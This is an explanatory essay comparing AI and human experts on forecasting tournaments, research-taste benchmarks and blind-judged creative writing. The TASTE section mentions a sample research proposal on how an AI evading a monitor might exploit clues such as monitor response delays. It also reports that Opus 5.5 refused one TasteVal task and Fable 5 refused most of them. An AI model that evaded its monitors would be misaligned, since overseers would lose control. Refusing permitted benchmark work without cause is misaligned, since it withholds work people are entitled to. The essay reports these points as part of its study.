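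Metaculus gives people and AI the same questions in the same season, so their scores can be compared without adjusting for difficulty. Its *FutureEval* programme includes a leaderboard of standard models that all receive the same prompt, contests between developers' own forecasting bots, and forecasts by a hand-picked group of people it calls Pros.

In spring 2026, Metaculus tested 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of these, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. For the bot team, Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that luck on those 99 could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. The score comparing the teams is zero if they are equally accurate and negative if the bots do worse. It is logarithmic, so on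 a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1% less.

| Match | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
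| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1, worked out from the p-value |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros in the first four matches, even though the underlying models were improving. In the next match, their score jumped from −20.0 to −1.25, closing almost the whole gap. The intervals are wide enough that the early decline may have been luck, but luck is a poor explanation for the jump.

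The Pros and the bots nearly tied in spring. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by more when they did better. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small. When Metaculus ranked the forecasters individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot.

This is partly because combining forecasts helped the bots. The best bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team on its own, while the ten bots combined scored −1.25. The individual ranking also used total points, so a bot lost ground whenever it missed a question. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th, but its average score was higher than those of six Pros. Its margin of error was large, and it may have been lucky in which questions it answered. Even so, the count of nine out of ten somewhat overstates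 how far ahead the individual people were.

In the summer match, which Wilson reported on 1 December 2026, the number of Pros who beat every bot fell from nine to four. The team score was −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval includes a lead of six points for either team, so the result does not show that they are equal. The change since spring was far too small to show whether the bots were still gaining or had reached a limit set by chance. A team of all 274 entrants scored −12.08, so the choice of bots still matters a great deal.

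The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. By 20 August, a bot was leading by 661 points to 621, and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In September, the Hindustan Times reported the first AI victory in a seasonal Cup.

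De Neufville, who works with Preseen, likens these results to exhibition matches. The standings support that caution. Partway through the summer, only two of the top ten people from spring were in the top ten again, and Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th. When more than a thousand people and bots compete on fifty questions, luck partly determines who wins. Metaculus says the autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

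### Better judgment or more research

The bots improved partly because their developers built better systems around the models. Such a system, often called a *scaffold*, runs searches, collects several forecasts from one or more models and combines them. Metaculus estimated that in autumn 2025 a good scaffold improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models did. Prize-winning bots called a model about 28 times per question, and the others about 7 times. But a scaffold can't make up for a weak model. In the earlier tournaments, the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots running the newest models reached the top five.

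This makes it harder to infer the quality of AI judgment from the scores. In 2025 de Neufville wrote that the best models could not compete with the best people, but he changed his mind a year later. He still thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, because models lack the unspoken knowledge of how things tend to go that people gain from living. He now thinks this matters less. Human forecasters often substitute judgment for analysis they have no time to do. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week, so it needs fewer shortcuts. For one question Preseen's bot read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

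If he is right, AI has reached parity partly by making judgment less necessary. This doesn't matter to someone who just needs a forecast, since an accurate probability is equally useful however the forecaster reached it, but it matters more for predicting how well AI will do in other domains. More research can replace judgment when there are facts that bear on the answer, as there are for an election in Ethiopia. It is less helpful to an editor choosing between two endings for a novel.

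The argument has limits even within forecasting. A forecaster still has to decide which past cases resemble the present one and how much weight to give them. The bots now do this well enough to compete with Pros who also have search engines and language models. De Neufville lists failures of judgment that the bots still show, including overconfidence and missed connections, but notes that people have these problems too.

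### Is the human standard fair?

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI, but its objections still deserve an answer on their merits. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it argues that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with people who stopped competing in July 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It could also fail if forecasters find it easier to beat the market on hard questions than on easy ones, because the adjustment assumes that difficulty makes no difference. Dominus found that it does for the average entrant, but correcting for the superforecasters' particular mix of market questions changed their lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. This answers one concern about the market half of the benchmark, but it can't show how today's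 superforecasters would do on current questions with current AI tools.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts, and no result had appeared by early December. Until then, the Metaculus matches are the best reply to this objection, because they use new human forecasts every season. Good Judgment cited those matches to support its position, quoting Metaculus's statement that the Pros had led "by a large margin". The Pros did so in 2024 and 2025, but not in either 2026 match.

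Another complaint is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment says that discussion and updating are essential to its method, and that teams were consistently more accurate than individuals in randomised trials. Taking the median of 39 forecasts provides some of a team's advantage because individual errors partly cancel out, but forecasters working alone can't learn a fact that only one of them noticed. The Metaculus matches also combine forecasts by formula. Neither benchmark therefore tests AI against people who argue with one another and revise their answers for weeks, which is what Good Judgment's clients pay for. The company says it has not found AI equal to its superforecasters in that work, though it describes the sample as small.

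Good Judgment also finds many of the questions too easy. Its examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. ForecastBench counts both as market questions, although sports and climate databases contain much of the information needed to answer them. Dominus found that half of all market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the outcomes nearly certain before anyone made a forecast.

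A test full of easy questions makes parity between AI and superforecasters easier to reach, because both tend to get them right. Metaculus writes its questions by hand and still found near-parity, which suggests that easy questions don't explain the whole result. However, its questions resolve within months, and many concern published figures or scheduled events. Nobody has yet run the kind of contest Good Judgment would prefer, with topics chosen by real decision-makers, repeated updates and a range of time horizons.

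### Copying the market

The most serious objection is that AI systems may copy the judgment of human traders. Bastani and colleagues raised it themselves in October 2025. GPT-4.5 outscored the other models on market questions, including newer ones, but its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. Staying close to those prices was a good way to score well, but the score is therefore weak evidence of the model's own forecasting ability.

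Dominus later examined 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

Dominus is slightly too harsh in describing this as losing to the price the entries were shown. The test uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the day it was due. The price in the prompt was about ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077, so an entry that copied it perfectly would look slightly worse than the market. In a separate count that uses the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than they would have by submitting that price unchanged.

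ForecastBench's own test models had no access to news, and they scored much better on market questions when they were given the market price. Without the price, they scored 51.5 on the index, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, though repeating the price would have scored 70.9. A model with no news is at a severe disadvantage on current events, so the 51.5 is weak evidence of how well it reasons. But the models did show poor judgment in how they used the price, because they usually made the forecast worse when they departed from it.

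Cassi's leading entry, however, beat the due-date price by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, which neither could have done by copying that price. Each result is significant when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), but neither is significant after correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that testing the two separately is fair because other people had already singled them out. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi for ranking first on much of the same data.

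Bastani and colleagues report that Cassi's system also compares its forecast with the market price and, if the two differ significantly, has a model review the forecast and perhaps change it. This step improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01, as much as the insight did in the example of the 80% event. The superforecasters in 2024 also saw market prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right".

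Market prices contain useful information, so it is sensible for a forecaster to use them. The question is whether AI adds anything when the market is wrong. The Financial Times tested this on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters beat the market, partly because they kept their forecast of a September 2025 rate cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s and the AI had been below 90%.

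This is weak evidence that humans forecast better. The Federal Reserve makes eight such decisions a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen. When a cut happens, saying 100% instead of 92% improves the score by less than 0.01, but a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets the worst possible score.

The company's other evidence comes from elections. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the company's forecasters scored 0.086 on 16 US Senate contests and the betting site Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska, and a Republican win would widen the gap. More than a third of the lead came from Iowa, where superforecasters gave the winner 52% and the market gave 43%. They were also more confident than the market about Democrats who won in Ohio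 and Michigan, so a single correct view about the national mood might explain most of the result. The comparison suggests that skilled people can still forecast better than a betting market, but it did not include any AI.

### Long-range and unprecedented questions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. ForecastBench posts preliminary results after about ten days and adds a system to its main leaderboard after 50 days. It includes some longer-range questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, but these can contribute little to a ranking made in 2026.

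Until the outcome of a long-range AI forecast is known, people can only compare it with other forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave a 7% chance and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring about consistency, but all three may have relied on the same facts and habits of reasoning. Waiting until 2040 would barely help to rank them, because the two AI forecasts will differ by only 0.003 in Brier score if the rate has not halved by then.

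Questions without precedent are harder still, because AI forecasters are best at finding similar past cases and counting how they turned out. Progress in AI is the best-documented example. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one.

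Someone who underestimates the general speed of AI will be wrong about dozens of questions at once, so these misses are not independent and may all come from a single mistake. They still show that a good record on ordinary questions does not guarantee good judgment about a new kind of event. Alexander reached a similar conclusion when two AI forecasters gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI down. He had hoped a treaty was more likely, and he decided the question lay outside what the forecasters were good at. He may be right, but people tend to say this about forecasts they dislike.

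*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that tried to predict several years of AI development. Most of the essay's technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not. Technical progress followed trends that a careful reader could extend, while politics had no such trends. One human forecast can't show how well AI would do, but AI would face the same lack of trends in politics.

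Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they choose one course over another. Alexander describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year before he wrote, in which AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models did not seem to fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test. Conditional forecasts are also slow to score, because a forecast about what follows from a Democratic victory cannot be scored if the Democrats lose.

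Even a correct conditional forecast may not show causation. The economy might do badly after a Democratic victory because a bad economy led people to vote for the Democrats. Determining whether the victory itself did harm would require knowing how the same economy would have done under the other party, which later events don't reveal.

The institute gets around this by using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can see how both choices turn out and score a causal forecast against the results. The real world is much harder to predict than the game, but the method requires only that AI's accuracy falls by a similar amount in both when the questions change from ordinary to causal, which nobody has yet shown.

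## Research taste scored by experimental results and by expert opinion

A researcher who picks one experiment over another is forecasting what would happen if each were run. In politics, later events rarely settle such conditional forecasts, but in machine learning the researcher can often try both options and compare. Part of research taste is therefore nearly as easy to score as code, while another part, such as knowing which problems matter, may take years to test. Two benchmarks from 2026 test different parts. On TasteVal, which scores experiments by their results, the best AI model beat human experts. But on TASTE, which scores judgments by whether experienced researchers share them, the best model did clearly worse than people, and most models did no better than chance.

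### Experiments scored by their results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) contains eight tasks in AI research and development. The tasks are secret so that solutions can't reach the models' training data, but the topics include choosing training text, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts.

They did publish one example that they left out of the test. The researcher gets about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average loss on good-quality text, with every language weighted equally. An equal split would give each language about 55 million tokens, but the pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, against 1.47 billion of Chinese. It also includes spam, cookie notices and machine translations. The researcher has to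 decide how often to repeat the Zulu, which pages to throw out and in what order to present the rest.

A test like this would normally reward programming skill as well as experimental skill, so Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work. The person or model under test, called the *Researcher*, only describes experiments and interprets the results. An AI agent, the *Coder*, writes and runs the code. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether it is working for a human or another model. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, it scored about the same as when it directed a separate Coder, so the division doesn't seem to distort the results.

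Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI research. Time spent thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, but the whole attempt can last at most 120 hours. After an experiment, the Researcher sees a score on one set of data, but the final score comes from a second set that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn set the human standard by recruiting 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models and without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. The comparison favours the humans, because it sets their best attempt against a model's average over all its attempts, usually six per task.

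### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the computing time the expert standard needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach it. Two attempts rarely end with equal scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker one's final score. If an expert ends with a score after 40 hours that the model passed after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, so experts needed less than three hours to match what it achieved in 40.

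Opus 5.5 came first with 2.3. At that rate, a result that the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach would take the model about 17. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from about 35 hours down to about 9. The whole interval is above 1, so the model's lead probably isn't due to luck, but it could be slight or very large.

The interval is wide mainly because the test has so few tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do. A model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more. Jaffe and Sherburn combine them with a geometric mean, so a model that was ten times as efficient as the expert on one task and about half as efficient on another would also average 2.3. The average therefore doesn't show that Opus 5.5 has better taste on every kind of problem.

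Once a model passes the expert's final score, a direct comparison measures only how quickly it got there and ignores any later progress. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with the best attempts by an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and convert the result into human units. The conversion assumes that the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts is the same at every score, which adds some uncertainty to the 2.3 figure.

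A multiplier of 2 means the same result in half the time on the same chip, which isn't equivalent to using half as many chips for the same time, because a long series of experiments allows more rounds of learning than a large batch run at once. The multiplier also doesn't include cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary, so a fixed budget could pay for far more attempts by the model.

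### Faster, but only slightly better

Jaffe and Sherburn also report a *performance multiplier*, which compares final scores regardless of time. On this scale, a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert's solution gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
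| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Before December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled about every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant break in its trend. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose eightfold, while the performance multiplier rose 63%.

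The two trends are compatible because improvements get harder to find, so a large advantage in efficiency can produce only a small advantage in score. Suppose that near the expert's level, every doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to the score. A model 2.3 times as efficient as the expert would then finish at about 1.12, close to the 1.14 that Opus 5.5 achieved.

A laboratory short of computing time gains a lot from getting the same result more than twice as fast. But the final scores, which are barely above the best human ones, are better evidence of whether AI now has better judgment than a good researcher. The 3-month doubling time is a poor guide to how quickly AI's research judgment is improving.

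Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a test that came closer to measuring judgment without feedback. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each score. The error is the size of the mistake relative to how much scores had been changing from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, and randomness in training makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed half of that gap. The error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year, and on the current trend models would close 90% of the gap only in 2030. Predicting results and choosing experiments are different skills, but the contrast with the rapid gain in efficiency suggests that much of that gain came from using results well once they arrived.

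### What TasteVal leaves out

An obvious objection is that TasteVal measures skill at optimising a known metric. The Researcher receives a problem that somebody else chose and a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, so the domain is checkable by the standards of the earlier sections. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they don't measure the choice of problems, and that frontier AI research rarely has such a clean signal.

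They partly tested the objection by hiding the metric on four tasks. The Researcher knew only that a score existed and had to invent its own way to measure progress. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version and would probably also have done worse without the metric, so 0.54 probably underestimates how the model would compare with them under equal conditions. The result still suggests that even the experimental part of taste depends heavily on good feedback.

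Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions by how much they departed from published methods, using an AI model to search the literature. Most of the weaker attempts adjusted a standard recipe, and most of the stronger ones combined several known methods. They found no invented components in these submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. Of the human submissions, 20% adjusted a standard recipe, 72% combined known methods, 8% changed a known component, and none qualified as an invention. TasteVal therefore offers evidence that its tasks seldom call for invention, but none that people are more inventive than models.

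The experts had one clear advantage in interpreting results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest humans began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Mistaking noise for progress is more harmful when feedback is weak, so failing to repeat experiments could hurt a model's research more outside the benchmark than within it.

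### Proposals scored by expert opinion

Much of AI safety research has no quick metric, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used the opinions of experienced safety researchers as the ground truth in *TASTE*. They started with 93 research proposals from a fellowship programme at Anthropic and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have motivated them. The same model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. One of the new proposals was to study whether an AI system trying to evade a monitor would benefit from clues it can observe while running, such as delays in the monitor's responses.

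Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the new proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (comparable to a full-time safety researcher's work) and stated their confidence. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

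Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals agreed with the preferences of researchers from the other pair only 53% of the time, where 50% is chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all levels of confidence, but among judgments held with strong confidence it rose from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues therefore credit the combination of discussion and strong confidence.

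For the benchmark, they kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. They also used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. To estimate how well another expert would do, they drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers who had not discussed it with the first, and checked whether the same proposal scored higher. It did 77% of the time. A more conventional measure, which uses only cases where the same second researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

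Fable 5, released earlier in 2026, did best, choosing the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range that guessing would produce, and the lowest score was about 41%.

### How much weight the gap can bear

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 tests out of 100, so Fable 5 is only just outside that range. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would be around 40% or 50%. If the pairs were independent, the 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate would be about two and a half standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence that people did better. But the 92 pairs are made from only 50 proposals, so the evidence is weaker than that.

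Other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions, against roughly 79% agreement among researchers on similar pairs. To average 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the remaining 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. A score that far below chance indicates a consistent mistake. Baig and colleagues trace it to the models focusing on how well each proposal answered the question, which both the models and the researchers had been told not to do. When they removed the question, the models' accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

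This looks like a side effect of training models to follow instructions. It may be easier to fix than a lack of taste, but it is still a failure of judgment, because the models had the guidance and did not apply it. Some models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals were shown in reverse order.

The human judgments were hasty. Researchers had 90 minutes to read and rate 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the text. A supervisor deciding whether to spend four months on a project would take longer and might reach a different view.

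The models also did little reasoning, typically producing between a few hundred and a few thousand tokens before answering. In TasteVal, by contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its compute multiplier was 2.11, compared with 1.29 under the ordinary setting, although the interval for the improvement includes zero. On TASTE, Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model to improve with higher effort settings in both formats that Baig and colleagues tried, so longer thinking would not necessarily help the others.

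The researchers had also talked to a colleague before giving their final scores, whereas each model worked alone. Without discussion, human agreement was near chance, and on the average pair the researchers had no consensus for a model to match. The result therefore supports the narrower conclusion that models trail researchers who have discussed the proposals and feel sure of their view.

The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may have made the test harder for AI as well. Opus 4.6 wrote many more drafts than they needed and helped select the best, so any weakness it could recognise was less likely to end up in the benchmark. The remaining differences would tend to be ones that Opus 4.6 misses, and other models with similar training may miss them too.

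### Later publications as the verdict

Measuring taste by citations avoids the need for a panel of experts. TastyBench, an early attempt from December 2025, ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations. Models read short descriptions of the ideas in two papers at a time, without results, and picked the more promising one. The leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were all about equally bad at reproducing the ranking. This is weak evidence that they have poor taste, because every paper already had at least 20 citations, which excluded the obvious failures, and papers also gain citations from famous authors and fashionable topics, which the descriptions did not reveal. Later researchers have trained models to predict citations, which tests whether the skill can be taught.

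*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a collection of literature that ended in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, and measured how closely these matched papers from 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions well but were far behind human researchers in the concrete approaches. Another 2026 study identified the earlier work that had probably inspired each of a set of published papers, then asked models for a new idea based on the same material. The models mostly proposed bridging existing lines of research and combining methods, while the human papers were more varied.

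Both comparisons show that AI ideas differ from human ones, but not that they are worse. *IdeaTaste* would give no credit for proposing an excellent experiment that nobody ran in 2026, and would give a high score for proposing a dull one that many people ran. The lack of variety is a better reason for concern. If many laboratories rely on similar models and receive the same few kinds of idea, a field could neglect promising directions even when each proposal is sensible.

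### The next step in a research session

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that combines results with opinion. The company reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher or the AI had made the better choice.

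Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview, the company's best in April 2026, won 64%. All the moments were ones where the human had room for improvement, so 64% doesn't show that the model had better judgment than the researchers, as Anthropic warns. The selection also makes 51% a weak result, because Opus 4.5 won barely half the comparisons even though the human's choice was known to have gone badly.

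The company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. So the judge did not automatically favour another Claude model, though it could still mildly prefer Claude's phrasing. A representative sample of research decisions would contain both kinds of moment in unknown proportions, so the overall win rate could be anywhere between the two figures.

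The trend across models is more informative, since every model faced the same 129 moments. It suggests that within five months models got better at judging what to do next in work with no fixed metric. Anthropic has an interest in showing progress, but it also says that large gaps remain in choosing goals, and that for now humans have the advantage in knowing which problems matter and which results to trust.

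### Ideas before and after execution

Expert opinion about an untested idea can be a poor guide to how the idea will work out. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Some wrote research ideas, and reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from a model rated the model's as more novel.

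In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers carry out AI and human ideas, and reviewers then judged the finished work. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ones, and the advantage the AI ideas had when reviewers judged the ideas alone disappeared.

These experiments used models from 2024, which are now badly out of date, so they are weak evidence about the quality of AI ideas today. They are more useful as evidence that reviewers who read only a proposal can miss problems that appear as soon as somebody tries it, and TASTE relies entirely on such reviewers.

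### Why the tests disagree

Differences in how recent the models were explain little of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues published in August 2026 and Jaffe and Sherburn in October, and the two studies tested several of the same models.

| Model | Compute multiplier on TasteVal (best expert = 1) | Result on TASTE (researchers = 77%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | Not tested |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | Not distinguishable from chance |
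| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | Not distinguishable from chance |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | Not distinguishable from chance |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | Not distinguishable from chance |
| Fable 5 | Not tested, because it refused most tasks | 60% |

Opus 5.0 was roughly level with the best experts at running experiments, but it couldn't reliably tell which proposals experienced researchers preferred. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 might do better on TASTE, though that would depart from the pattern in the table, where higher scores on one test did not come with visibly higher scores on the other.

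Subject matter is not a sufficient explanation either. TASTE covers AI safety and most of TasteVal does not, but Anthropic reports a safety project in which AI agents did very well when they had a numerical score to improve. The project studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and humans had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

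This leaves the skill being tested and the ground truth. TasteVal tests whether a researcher can improve a solution over many rounds of experiments, while TASTE tests whether a reader can recognise a good project before any experiments. Results from political science support the idea that these are separate skills. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* found the opposite pattern, with models doing better on broad directions than on concrete approaches, but directions are much easier to match because a field usually has only a few popular ones at a time and many ways to pursue them.

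The ground truth matters because agreement with an expert is only a proxy for being right. Suppose that one proposal in each TASTE pair is better, and that every researcher picks it with the same probability, independently of the others. For two researchers to agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with the benchmark's answers only 87% of the time, and Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. Random human error therefore lowers a model's score, but by far too little to explain the gap.

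Shared error is harder to rule out. The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and may share favourite methods and blind spots. If so, they could often agree with one another while being right less than 87% of the time, and a model with better judgment would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The same problem arises when researchers rate conceptual arguments to test AI.

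Running the projects would help to settle this. If the 50 proposals are as ambitious as the human ones behind them, each would take one or two researchers four months and use up to $60,000 of computing. All 50 would take nearly 17 years of project time, though teams could work in parallel, and up to $3 million of computing. The results would show whether the researchers or the models were better at predicting which methods work. Questions of that kind were behind 23% of the researchers' disagreements. Another 21% came from how to weigh a project's importance against its novelty and its chance of success, which researchers could still disagree about after seeing every result.

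## Fiction and poetry judged blind by readers

Running two research projects can settle a disagreement about which is better, but no similar test exists for a poem, so studies of literary quality treat readers' choices as the ground truth. In the usual design, readers see two passages written to the same brief, one by a person and one by AI, in random order and without knowing which is which. Researchers then count how often readers pick each one.

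A blind comparison can show whether readers can tell AI writing from human writing, or which of the two they prefer. A reader may recognise the AI's work and still like it better. A reader's choice in a single sitting is only a proxy for whether the work is good by standards that take decades to settle.

Researchers hide who wrote a text because a label can change how readers rate it. Porter and Machery (2024) asked 696 people to rate poems on 14 qualities, including beauty and originality. Nature Asia reports that people who thought AI had written a poem rated it lower on 13 of them than people who thought a human had, whoever actually wrote it. The label mattered less in a test on short fiction described in *Know Your Author* (2026). Stories labelled as human averaged 4.72, stories labelled as AI 4.52 and unlabelled stories 4.37, differences small enough to be due to chance.

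Researchers who hide the author must still choose the judges, and general readers, trained writers and AI models can reach opposite verdicts on the same text.

### Two early verdicts

Professional writers far outscored AI in *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023). Eight writing experts helped devise 14 yes-or-no tests of a short story's creativity, and ten other experts applied them to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words. Professionals wrote 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36. On average, the professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's about 30% and ChatGPT's 9%.

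Porter and Machery found the opposite with ordinary readers, using a model from the same period. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a famous poet such as Shakespeare or Sylvia Plath and five written by ChatGPT-3.5 in that poet's style. They did slightly worse than chance at telling the AI poems from the human ones. Among the 696 people in the ratings experiment, those who were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated the AI poems higher.

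Porter and Machery suggest that people liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. Since people also expected to prefer human poetry, they assumed the poems they liked were written by humans. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the AI poems in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Davis knew which poems were ChatGPT's, so he did not judge them blind, but his opinion is compatible with the experiment because readers can like banal poems.

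These studies differ in genre, length and scoring as well as in their judges, so they can't show that the judges caused the opposite results.

### The same passages, two kinds of judge

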